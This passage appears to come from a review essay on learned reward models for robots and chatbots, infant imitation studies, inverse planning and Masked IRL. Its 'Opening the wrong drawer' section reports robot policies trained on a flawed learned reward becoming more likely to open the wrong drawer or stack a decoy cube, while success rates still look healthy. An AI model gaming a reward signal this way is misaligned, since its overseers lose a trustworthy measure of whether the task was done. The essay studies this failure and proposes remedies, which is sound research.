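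On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND's reward raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. One task added heavy visual clutter, another required a new arrangement of a cup and plate, and a third used an unfamiliar kind of instruction ("put the fruit-colored object in the box"). A person also told the robot when it had succeeded, so the learned reward doesn't account for all of the improvement. But it clearly contributed, because another learned reward, VLC, only raised success from 8% to 10%.

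Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models, which take both images and text, to score a robot's finished attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, so they created failures by changing the instructions paired with the videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove deserves a 5 if that was the instruction, but a 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also created failures by cutting some videos short.

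When the smaller of their two models was trained without those artificial failures, its average error across the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points. Its error barely changed on RoboArena, the one source with natural failures (0.797 without the artificial failures, 0.806 with them). Every remaining training video from the other sources had a score of 5, so the model may have learned to give high scores whenever it recognised one of those robots. Lee and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and attribute the result more generally to a lack of varied failures.

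The benchmark has 2,831 attempts, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested (0.665), slightly below GPT-5 mini's (0.691). But errors varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one source and 1.366 on another, and the larger RoboReward model's error reached 1.394 on videos of two robot arms handling towels.

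Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model designed for robotics, but it gave full marks to one attempt that left the drawer closed.

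In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with lower error on held-out videos trained better policies (a correlation of 0.83). They compared reward models at very different stages of training, including one with no training on the task, so the correlation shows that a poor reward model usually trains a poor policy. A policy could still exploit one error in an otherwise accurate model, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Tien and colleagues, whose rewards were accurate on held-out data but useless for training.

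Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for scale in *Robometer*. They trained a vision-language model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Progress at each moment of a failed attempt is hard to judge, so the model also learns to pick which of two videos better follows an instruction. They tested it on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, with new scenes and camera angles. Three of the six robot types (counting a human hand as one) did not appear in the training data.

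The model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts with a rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model. The correlation fell to 0.54 for a version trained without failures, and to 0.31 for one trained without failures or comparisons. Correlation with elapsed time in successful videos, a popular measure, barely distinguished the three versions, ranging only from 0.93 to 0.95.

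*TOPReward* (2026) gets its reward from a pretrained vision-language model, without any reward training. It asks the model whether a video shows the task being completed and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. The method tracked progress on its own benchmark of 130 real-world tasks, but its rank correlation in Liang and colleagues' test was only 0.13.

Robometer was also more useful for training. On one task, it raised a real robot arm's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Liang and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object.

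### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer made a similar mistake. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The simulator recorded which drawer moved. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead.

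Training on Robometer's score raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy on the simulator's record of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training on RoboReward's score also raised wrong-drawer failures, by 11.6 points, while successes rose by 5.9.

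They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row of this table.

| Reward used for training in simulation | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on edited videos | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the training was working. The reward model's accuracy would have looked good too. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, it does so only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

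The overall accuracy A is a weighted average of the accuracy on wrong-drawer failures, A_W, and on all other failures, A_N:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda) A_N$$

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. At the starting rates, λ is about 0.17, which implies that Robometer is right about 91% of the time on the other failures. Most of those attempts make little progress and are easy to recognise. The harmful behaviour was already in the test data, unlike the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiment, but the average hid it.

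Training made this behaviour more common because it scored well compared with what the robot usually did. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that penalty produces each trajectory ξ with probability

$$\pi^*(\xi) \propto \pi_0(\xi)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\xi)}{\beta}\right)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed and score 0.6, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.55, and the remaining 69% score 0.2. With β at 0.5, the shares become 28%, 21% and 51%. Successes score highest, but wrong-drawer failures still increase because both replace the low-scoring attempts. (The scores in this example are invented.)

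Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would cause trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it didn't rise.

Their remedy is to redraw each frame of the video before scoring it, with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position. Opening the upper drawer then no longer earns any reward. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures in both simulated tasks and on the real arm. The method depends on being able to redraw the scene, which is easy in a simulator. It uses no extra training data, but it adds the assumption that only named objects matter, which would be wrong if the robot had to move something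 else out of the way first.

Robometer's training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction, so that it would learn to give no reward for doing the wrong task. But two tasks drawn from a large dataset usually differ in much more than which drawer moves, so these pairs may have done little to teach it to distinguish tasks that differ only in that detail.

### Rewording the instruction

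The reward can also depend on how someone phrases the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 videos of real robots, with about nine rewordings of each instruction. For example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three language models checked whether each rewording kept the original meaning. In a sample of 210 rewordings, they caught 24 of the 25 that people judged to have a different meaning.

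Some rewordings described the result instead of the action, or the reverse. For 60.7% of the videos, at least one of these rewordings changed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdict between pass and fail. Across individual rewordings, the verdict differed from the original in 26.4% of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory outputs on 16.4% of videos, and the smaller RoboReward model did so on 8.6%. Jeung and colleagues attribute the lower rate to RoboReward's training on robot trajectories, but the benchmark comes from the same data sources as that training, which probably gave RoboReward an advantage.

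### What language reward models memorise

Chatbot reward models learn from much larger collections of human choices between two answers. Researchers fit them with the Bradley-Terry model, then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The true reward is unknown, so researchers instead audit the reward model to find which properties of an answer affect its score.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's prediction for a pair of answers improves when that pair is in its training data. They call this counterfactual memorisation:

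$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the person's actual choice. If p averages 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.60 without it, memorisation is 0.35. Memorisation is zero whether p averages 0.95 in both cases or 0.30 in both, so Verhoeven and colleagues also examine the two averages separately. To estimate them, they trained the same one-billion-parameter model 25 times on different subsets of the data, leaving each pair out of five of the runs.

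The study used PRISM, which has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, with answers from 21 chatbots. It also used part of COMMUNITY, with about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, where all the answers at each point in a conversation come from the same chatbot. The study described each answer with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request, and added information about the users and chatbots. A second model used these features to predict memorisation, and explained 39% of its variation in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY.

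The reward models memorised easy pairs most, meaning pairs where people rated one answer far above the other. Having such a pair in the training data made the reward model much more confident about it, but large rating gaps barely helped the model on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues would prefer a model that memorises close calls and learns general rules for obvious ones. In PRISM, the training procedure used the size of the rating gap directly, which may explain part of this result. However, the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the procedure didn't use the gap size directly.

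In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models favoured the style of the chatbots that people usually preferred. When someone chose an answer from a less popular chatbot, the models did much worse if they hadn't trained on that pair. This is much like the laptop problem, with a good chatbot's style in place of the laptop.

That shortcut isn't available in COMMUNITY, where both answers come from the same chatbot. The reward models instead memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or topics, and consider the recruitment method the most significant difference.

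The reward models also relied too much on a few simple cues. On unseen pairs, they gave higher scores to longer and more complex answers. When the person had preferred the simpler answer, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only after training on it. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. The models also learned a general preference for answers that comply with the request, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. Sycophancy, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* lists among the usual shortcuts, had little effect overall.

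These are associations, so they don't prove that the reward models use each feature internally. The estimates for held-out pairs are also noisy because each comes from only five models. The models were small by current standards, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Giving less weight to suspect examples

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a reward model from learning surface cues. Before training, they used simple rules to create versions of each preferred answer with the same content but, for instance, plainer formatting or fewer stock phrases. If the reward model's preference depends on the content, these changes shouldn't affect it much.

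Let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and let m_k be the same difference after the k-th alteration. For a pair with K altered versions, the sensitivity is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot (\text{share of alterations that make } m_k \text{ negative})$$

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. The pair's weight in training is 1 − s, with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose m is 1.0 and there is one altered version. If m₁ is 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. If m₁ is −0.2, the sensitivity is at least 1.2 and the weight drops to 0.1.

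The largest gains came on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score about 50%, so the method raised the smaller model from below chance to chance. Accuracy on easy pairs stayed at about 91% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger. On another benchmark, RewardBench2, the larger model's overall score hardly changed (67.9 to 68.0).

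The weights helped only when Liu and colleagues kept updating them. Calculating them once, before training, gave the smaller model an overall RM-Bench score of 66.4, below the 69.0 from ordinary training. Recalculating them throughout training gave a score of 73.1. Before training, the model hasn't yet learned to favour formatting, so it can't be used to identify which examples will teach it to do so.

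Reweighting also needs some examples that don't depend on the shortcut, and the original coffee tables provide none. The rules for altering answers cover only cues that someone has thought of.

### Has scale solved the problem?

The language studies can show which cues change a reward model's score, but not how far that score is from what people really want. Some preference for longer answers may be correct, because longer answers are sometimes better. Choosing between two texts also differs from demonstrating a task. The prompt already states the request, and the reward model doesn't have to infer the reason for a movement, such as a path around a laptop. So these studies are evidence about how reward models divide credit between correlated cues, but only indirect evidence about inverse reinforcement learning.

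The robot results are more direct, and they show that large-scale training helps a great deal. When Liang and colleagues replaced Robometer's pretrained vision-language model with a scaled-up version of ReWiND's network, trained on the same million trajectories, its score for ranking attempts fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The replacement also had 500 million parameters instead of four billion, so the loss of pretraining may not account for the whole drop.

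Larger models aren't reliably more robust, though. Jeung and colleagues tested models with rewordings that switched between action and result. The share of videos that received contradictory verdicts was 20.7% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 32.1% for the 27-billion-parameter version. It was 8.6% for the smaller RoboReward model and 11.4% for the larger one, even though the larger one scored attempts more accurately. Of two Llama 4 models, the larger did better, with 35.7% compared with 55.7% for the smaller. The choice of pretrained model may matter as much as its size. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found in *When Listening Becomes Easier* that robot policies built on different vision-language models varied substantially in how much they relied on visual shortcuts. They studied policies, but the reward models here start from similar pretrained models.

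Scale seems to have removed the shortcuts that the training data contradict and left others in place. Reward models trained on PRISM and COMMUNITY learned different shortcuts because the two datasets were collected differently. In robotics, some of the biggest improvements came from examples that researchers designed to rule out a particular shortcut, such as videos played backwards or paired with the wrong instruction. This training still didn't prevent the mistake of opening the neighbouring drawer.

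The robot reward models also avoid part of the original problem, because a person states the goal in words. Given the instruction "put the coffee on the far side of the table", their scores would depend on whether the cup got there. A robot that carried the cup over a phone would still complete the task, and nothing in the instruction would lower its score. The person's detour around the laptop is the only evidence that the route matters, but ReWiND and Robometer label a successful demonstration by elapsed time, so a video with the detour gets the same labels as one without it.

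## How people read the intent behind an action

Someone who sees a person steer a full cup around a laptop will probably work out why, and keep the cup away from a phone too. The argument that inferring intent helps learned reward functions work in new environments rests partly on the belief that people learn from demonstrations this way. Psychologists have tested that belief mainly on infants and young children, who readily copy adults and are often too young to understand a spoken explanation of the purpose.

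### Finishing an act that failed

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds five objects that his laboratory had made, so no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart if you pulled it hard. Another was a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it.

Forty children took part, in four groups of ten. One group watched an adult perform the intended act three times with each object. Another group watched him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He gave no sign of failure in words or facial expression. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

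| What the child saw | Trials in which the child performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| Adult succeeding | 76% |
| Adult trying and failing | 80% |
| Adult handling the object without trying | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

Children who had seen only failed attempts did as well as those who had seen the action succeed. They took 5.1 seconds on average against 4.0, which isn't a significant difference. A robot that cloned the adult's movements would have learned to repeat the failures, such as letting its hand slip.

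The movement itself might have suggested the result, without the children thinking about what the adult wanted. To test this, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off much as the adult's hands had. He tested 60 more children, half with the device and half with a person. Of those who watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Both groups watched almost continuously, so a lack of attention can't explain the gap. Meltzoff concluded that children this age understand people, but not machines, in terms of goals. He left open whether they think of an intention as a mental state that causes behaviour.

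Ten of the children saw the adult handle the objects without trying to do anything. Nine of them copied at least one of his pointless movements, such as pushing inwards on the ends of the dumbbell, which couldn't move. Only two of the other 30 children did anything similar. So children of the same age can complete an act whose purpose they recognise and also copy a movement that has no apparent purpose.

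### The lamp and the blanket

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested whether infants also consider why an adult chose one method over another. *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, describes that experiment and reports a modified replication. In the original experiment, an adult pretended to be cold, put a blanket around her shoulders, and lit a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. Her hands either rested on the table or held the blanket closed. A week later, the 14-month-olds were given the lamp to play with. Of those who had seen her hands free, 69% tried using their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. The experiment included only 27 infants.

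The original explanation was that infants expect people to act efficiently. If the adult could have used her hands but didn't, infants infer that she must have had a reason, so her method is worth copying. If she was holding a blanket, the reason is obviously that her hands were occupied, which doesn't apply to an infant with free hands.

Király and colleagues later found a problem with this explanation, which two of them had helped to propose. The explanation treats copying the head movement as rational in one condition and ignoring it as rational in the other, so hardly any result could count against it. All the infants also pressed the lamp with their hands. They usually did this first, so they already knew an easier way to light it when they tried their heads.

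Paulus and colleagues (including Bekkering, from the original team) proposed a simpler explanation called motor resonance, described in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017). On this account, seeing an action activates the infant's own motor programme for it if the two match closely enough. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, so they are more likely to copy an adult who does the same. In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, infants copied often when the adult rested each hand on a ball, even though this occupied her hands. They copied less when she held her empty hands in the air. When the researchers moved the lamp so that infants could reach it without steadying themselves, the difference between conditions disappeared. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model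 of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied that the results offered for this theory can be explained in other ways.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket was distracting. An adult wrapped up to the neck looks odd, and infants looking at the blanket may miss what she does with her head. They repeated the two original conditions, found the same pattern, and then added a condition in which the adult wore the blanket and held it closed throughout a five-minute play session before the demonstration. Her hands were still occupied when she lit the lamp, but 73% of these infants copied the head movement. Motor resonance can't easily explain this either, since her hands weren't on the table.

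Beisert and colleagues say that this rules out the rational explanation, because the play session should have made it even clearer that the adult couldn't use her hands. I'm a little more cautious, because she could have let go of the blanket. An infant who has watched her kick a ball for five minutes rather than free a hand might decide that the adult prefers not to use her hands.

Király and colleagues tested 69 infants and found the difference when the adult looked at the infants and called their names before the demonstration, but not when she gave the same demonstration without addressing them. The blanket and her posture were the same both times, so neither distraction nor motor resonance predicts this result. They now propose that an adult who addresses an infant seems to be teaching something, and the infant tries to work out what. If her hands are free, the lesson appears to include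 using the head.

The infants also copied something more general than the movement they saw. Of the 28 who tried using their heads, only three touched the lamp with the forehead first. The others used their mouths, noses or cheeks, or just leaned in close. In a second experiment, the adult stopped 2 cm short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and significantly fewer infants copied her. The infants in the first experiment seem to have learned to light the lamp with their heads, and those in the second had little to learn because the lamp never lit.

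Heimann and colleagues found no difference between the two conditions in 63 infants, tested partly in a laboratory and partly at home or in day care. The adult in their study didn't pretend to be cold, so the infants had less help understanding why her hands were under the blanket.

| Experiment | Copied after seeing hands free | Copied after seeing hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2002 | 69% | 21% |
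| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, after play in the blanket | not tested | 73% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

The original result seems to be real, since two other experiments that followed the procedure closely found nearly the same percentages. But small changes to the procedure can remove it, and researchers still disagree about its cause. The result is good evidence that the circumstances of a demonstration affect what infants copy, but much weaker evidence that infants reason about the adult's choice.

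### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy steps in a demonstration that don't serve its purpose, which psychologists call overimitation. This suggests that they learn more than the purpose alone. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes a three-year-old who twisted a pin 161 times after a demonstration, although the pin had no function.

One possible reply is that children mistake the useless step for a necessary one. According to Király and colleagues, Lyons and colleagues (2007) argued that children automatically see an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. Four-year-olds in their study stopped copying the extra steps when the objects weren't in contact, which made a causal link physically implausible. But Kenward (2012) found that preschoolers also copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary. He concluded that they saw the steps as the proper way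 of doing things.

Children may also copy to please or resemble the person who showed them. In a 2011 study by Nielsen and Blank, four-year-olds watched one adult include useless steps and another leave them out. The children copied fewer useless steps when the efficient adult handed them the apparatus. They still copied some, so a wish to please the person present doesn't fully explain the copying.

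On these accounts, children still look for a purpose, but "purpose" has a much broader meaning. Király and colleagues give the example of cutlery. Eating with your hands is easier, but a child who dismissed the fork as irrelevant to getting food into the mouth would miss something the parents care about. A robot has the same difficulty with a person who always sets a cup down with the handle to the right. This might be a habit, a courtesy to a right-handed guest, or an accident of how the person was standing. It would be as much of a mistake for the robot to ignore every detail that doesn't help move the cup as to copy every detail.

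The infant experiments showed that children can go beyond the movements they saw, but the children were given the same dumbbell or lamp that the adult had used. This leaves open a larger question for reward learning, which is whether a child who learned to keep a cup away from a laptop would also keep it away from a phone.

### Working backwards from an action to a goal

The idea that people infer goals by assuming efficient action can be made precise. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) called it inverse planning. Planning starts with a goal and finds a good action, while inverse planning starts with the action and asks which goals would have made it a good choice. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, point out that cognitive scientists and roboticists commonly use the same formula for this. If g is a possible goal, ξ is the observed action or trajectory, and C is the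 set of things the person could have done, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid \xi) \propto P(g)\,\frac{\exp(\beta R_g(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta R_g(\xi'))}$$

P(g) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, R_g is the reward of someone with that goal, and β is how reliably people choose the better option. The fraction is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with C in place of all possible trajectories.

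The lamp makes a convenient example. Suppose the adult either just wants light or specifically wants to light the lamp with her head, and the observer starts out 90% sure that she just wants light. Someone who just wants light gets 2 points for using a hand and 0 for using the head, because leaning forward is awkward. For someone who wants to use the head, the scores are reversed. Set β to 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

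Someone whose hands are free would use her head 12% of the time if she just wants light, and 88% of the time if she wants to use her head. Seeing one head touch therefore raises the probability that she wants to use her head from 10% to 45%. Seeing three head touches raises it to 98% if they are treated as separate choices. If her hands aren't available, C contains only the head touch, which has a probability of 1 under both goals, so the probability that she wants to use her head stays at 10%.

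The formula reproduces the 2002 result, but it doesn't explain why 73% of the infants in Beisert and colleagues' study copied an adult whose hands were occupied. It may be a better description of what a sensible observer should conclude than of what a 14-month-old does.

Inverse planning doesn't remove the ambiguity at the original coffee tables, because the two rules about the laptop make the detour equally likely. Someone who starts out 80% sure that the person is worried about liquids stays 80% sure. When people seem to see the right reason at once, they rely heavily on P(g), which comes from what they already know about coffee and laptops. A robot needs another source for that knowledge, and some recent systems use a language model.

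### What else the person could have done

The set C matters as much for robots as it does in the lamp example. Jonnavittula and Losey call it the demonstrator's choice set and study what happens when a robot misjudges it. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright, but the controls are so hard to use that even the best attempt spills three quarters of the cup.

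Suppose the possible outcomes are spilling none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a cup of coffee, and a robot sees a person spill three quarters. The robot considers two equally likely rewards, one that subtracts a point for every quarter of a cup spilled and one that adds a point. If the robot assumes that the person could have produced any of the five outcomes, it becomes 88% sure that the person wants to spill coffee. If it knows that the person could only have spilled three quarters or all of it, the same demonstration makes it 73% sure that the person wants the cup upright, because they spilled the smaller amount.

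Most inverse reinforcement learning methods compare the demonstration with everything the robot could do, which assumes the person had all the same options. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it's safer to assume too few options than too many, at least when the person always picks the best one available.

If the robot's set is too small but includes the demonstration, the demonstration is still the best option in it under the true reward, because removing alternatives can't change that. The true reward therefore remains possible. At worst, the set contains only the demonstration, so every reward explains it equally well and the robot learns nothing.

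If the set is too large, it may include a trajectory that the person would have preferred but couldn't produce. The person's demonstration then doesn't look like the best choice under the true reward, so the robot rules out that reward and may become certain of a wrong one. The proof doesn't cover people who make mistakes, whose demonstrations may not be the best option even in the smaller set.

The robot can't rely on people to show everything they are able to do, because people try to demonstrate good behaviour. In one calculation, a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and strongly prefers to tilt it. Even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen the cup turned over. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate the alternatives from each demonstration by adding random errors, using fewer joystick commands, or changing the commands less often.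 They assume that someone who managed the original could also have managed a clumsier version.

The researchers tested this with ten students, who used a joystick to give a real robot arm three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. They deliberately made the arm difficult to control. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The new method estimated the true reward more accurately and led to lower regret than a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything. It also did better than one that generated alternatives only by adding random errors. The students rated its behaviour significantly higher than that of both other methods.

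This is encouraging, but the study was small and the alternatives were well suited to people struggling with a joystick. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the method's settings may need tuning for each environment.

The same reasoning applies to the detour around the laptop. In the earlier calculation, the robot inferred a penalty because the person chose a detour scoring −2 instead of a direct path. But if the person guiding the arm couldn't reach across the laptop, they didn't reject the direct path, and the detour is no evidence of a penalty. A robot that ignores the person's limited reach may wrongly learn to avoid moving over laptops.

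### Demonstrating in order to teach

Inverse planning assumes that people act efficiently towards their own goals, but they often don't when teaching. Caregivers exaggerate their movements for infants, a behaviour psychologists call "motionese". *Moving higher and higher* explains that a slow or curved path towards an object can make the goal easier to see. It also cites Nagai and Rohlfing, who found that a simple model of visual attention could use these exaggerations to help a robot decide what to imitate.

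A robot that takes an exaggerated demonstration literally will misjudge what the person wants. Suppose passing a laptop at distance d carries a penalty of w/d, and the extra travel adds a penalty of c × d. The total penalty is lowest when w = c × d². If a person who normally passes at 20 cm swings out to 40 cm to make the lesson obvious, the robot infers a value of w that is four times too large. It will then make needlessly wide detours in normal use.

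The adults in the infant experiments were also performing. Meltzoff notes that the man with the dumbbell was only pretending to try to pull it apart, and his real aim was to look like someone who wanted to. The children were wrong about what he wanted at that moment, but they understood what he meant them to see. What a person wants and what they mean a robot to see can also differ, and a reward should usually follow what the person wants. For example, someone who exaggerates a detour for the robot's benefit doesn't want it to exaggerate every detour afterwards.

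Teachers can also make the purpose clear before they start. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, Fagard and colleagues tested 70 infants aged 16 months with a toy car that was out of reach and a rake that could pull it closer. Some infants only saw an adult use the rake. Others first saw her stretch towards the car and heard her say that she couldn't get it. According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use the rake when they had first seen what the adult wanted.

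## Robot experiments that tell the learner what matters during training

People can also make the purpose of a demonstration clear to a robot, most simply by stating it. Since 2024, several groups have built learners that use extra information to shrink the feasible reward set during training. This information can come from an instruction, an edit to the scene, a language model's prediction or an answer to a question about a single feature.

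### Marking the relevant parts of a scene

Masked IRL, from Hwang and colleagues, pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". In their experiments, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a person, a table and a laptop. The state is 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

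A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, then marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop instruction, it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant. A reward network then learns from the demonstrations in the usual maximum-entropy way, with the instruction as an extra input. During training, the program also adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each irrelevant number in turn, and penalises the network if the reward changes:

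$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|R(s^{(j)})-R(s)\big|\Big]$$

Here m_j is the mark for number j, and s^(j) is the state s with that number disturbed. The factor 1 − m_j is zero for relevant numbers, so the network can use them without penalty. The full objective is L_IRL + λL_mask, where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the penalty's strength.

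In the coffee example, let x₁ be 1 when liquid is near electronics, let x₂ be 1 when the gripper is near a laptop, and let the reward for a state be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the person says "keep the coffee away from electronics" and the language model marks only x₁ as relevant. The penalty is then the average change in reward when x₂ is disturbed, which is |w₂|/2 per state. The demonstrations at the original tables determine only the sum of the weights, say −1, so the weights (0, −1), (−0.5, −0.5) and the true weights (−1, 0) all fit equally well. Their penalties are 0.5, 0.25 and 0 per state, so the learner chooses the true weights.

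### When a mark is wrong

A simpler method would set the irrelevant inputs to zero, but the learner couldn't recover an input that the language model wrongly removed.

Suppose the language model marks x₁ as irrelevant by mistake, and the demonstrations now include a person detouring around a phone with no laptop nearby. The direct path has features (5, 0) and the detour scores −2. If the program deletes x₁, the direct path always scores 0, and the learner gives the detour a probability of only 12%. The soft penalty lets the learner use x₁ if the demonstrations are explained well enough to outweigh the penalty. If the penalty is averaged over states and λ is 1, the best trade-off is a w₁ of about −0.84. The direct path then scores −4.2, so the robot takes the detour despite the language model's mistake.

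If λ is 10 in this example, the penalty is large enough to keep w₁ at zero, just as if the program had deleted the input. Whether the learner can tolerate a wrong mark depends on λ, and also on having demonstrations that contradict the mark. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot, but their losses are on a different scale from this example. None of the original coffee-table demonstrations would contradict a wrong mark, so if the language model marked x₂ instead of x₁ there, the penalty would push the learner to "avoid laptops".

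Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. A simulated person could want more of each feature, want less of it or not care. That makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the person who cares about none of the features. The researchers trained the reward network on 40 preferences and fine-tuned it on 30 others, then measured its win rate on new layouts of the same objects.

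Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a network that received the instruction but no marks. Deleting inputs also beat that network when the marks were perfect. When the marks came from the language model, deleting inputs worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while Masked IRL kept its advantage.

### Vague instructions

People often leave out part of an instruction. They might say "Stay away" without saying from what, or just "Table". Hwang and colleagues gave these fragments to a second language model, GPT-5, along with the demonstration and a reference trajectory, the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstration passes farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, "Stay away" probably refers to the laptop.

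In five rounds of tests on six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. It made 1.12 suggestions on average, so it rarely listed several. GPT-4o then marked which numbers in the state were relevant, using each kind of instruction. In the table, precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that were marked, and F1 combines the two.

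| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarification raised precision a lot but slightly lowered recall. Missing a relevant number does more harm than marking an irrelevant one as relevant. When the language model misses a relevant number, the penalty pushes the network to ignore something the person cares about, whereas a wrongly marked number leaves the network no worse off than it would be without marks. With clear instructions, the language model's only errors were marking irrelevant numbers as relevant.

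With clarified instructions, Masked IRL had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the network trained on the vague instructions without marks. That comparison is somewhat generous, because Hwang and colleagues trained on the clarifications from the most accurate of the five rounds, and a robot's owner wouldn't know which round that was. The prompt also included worked examples for this scene, such as how to interpret a path that goes high above the table and over the laptop.

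### Results on a real arm

For the real robot, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. On preferences not used in training, Masked IRL's average regret was 59.4% lower than that of the network without marks when the marks were correct. It was 44.8% lower when the language model made the marks, so most of the benefit remained despite the model's mistakes.

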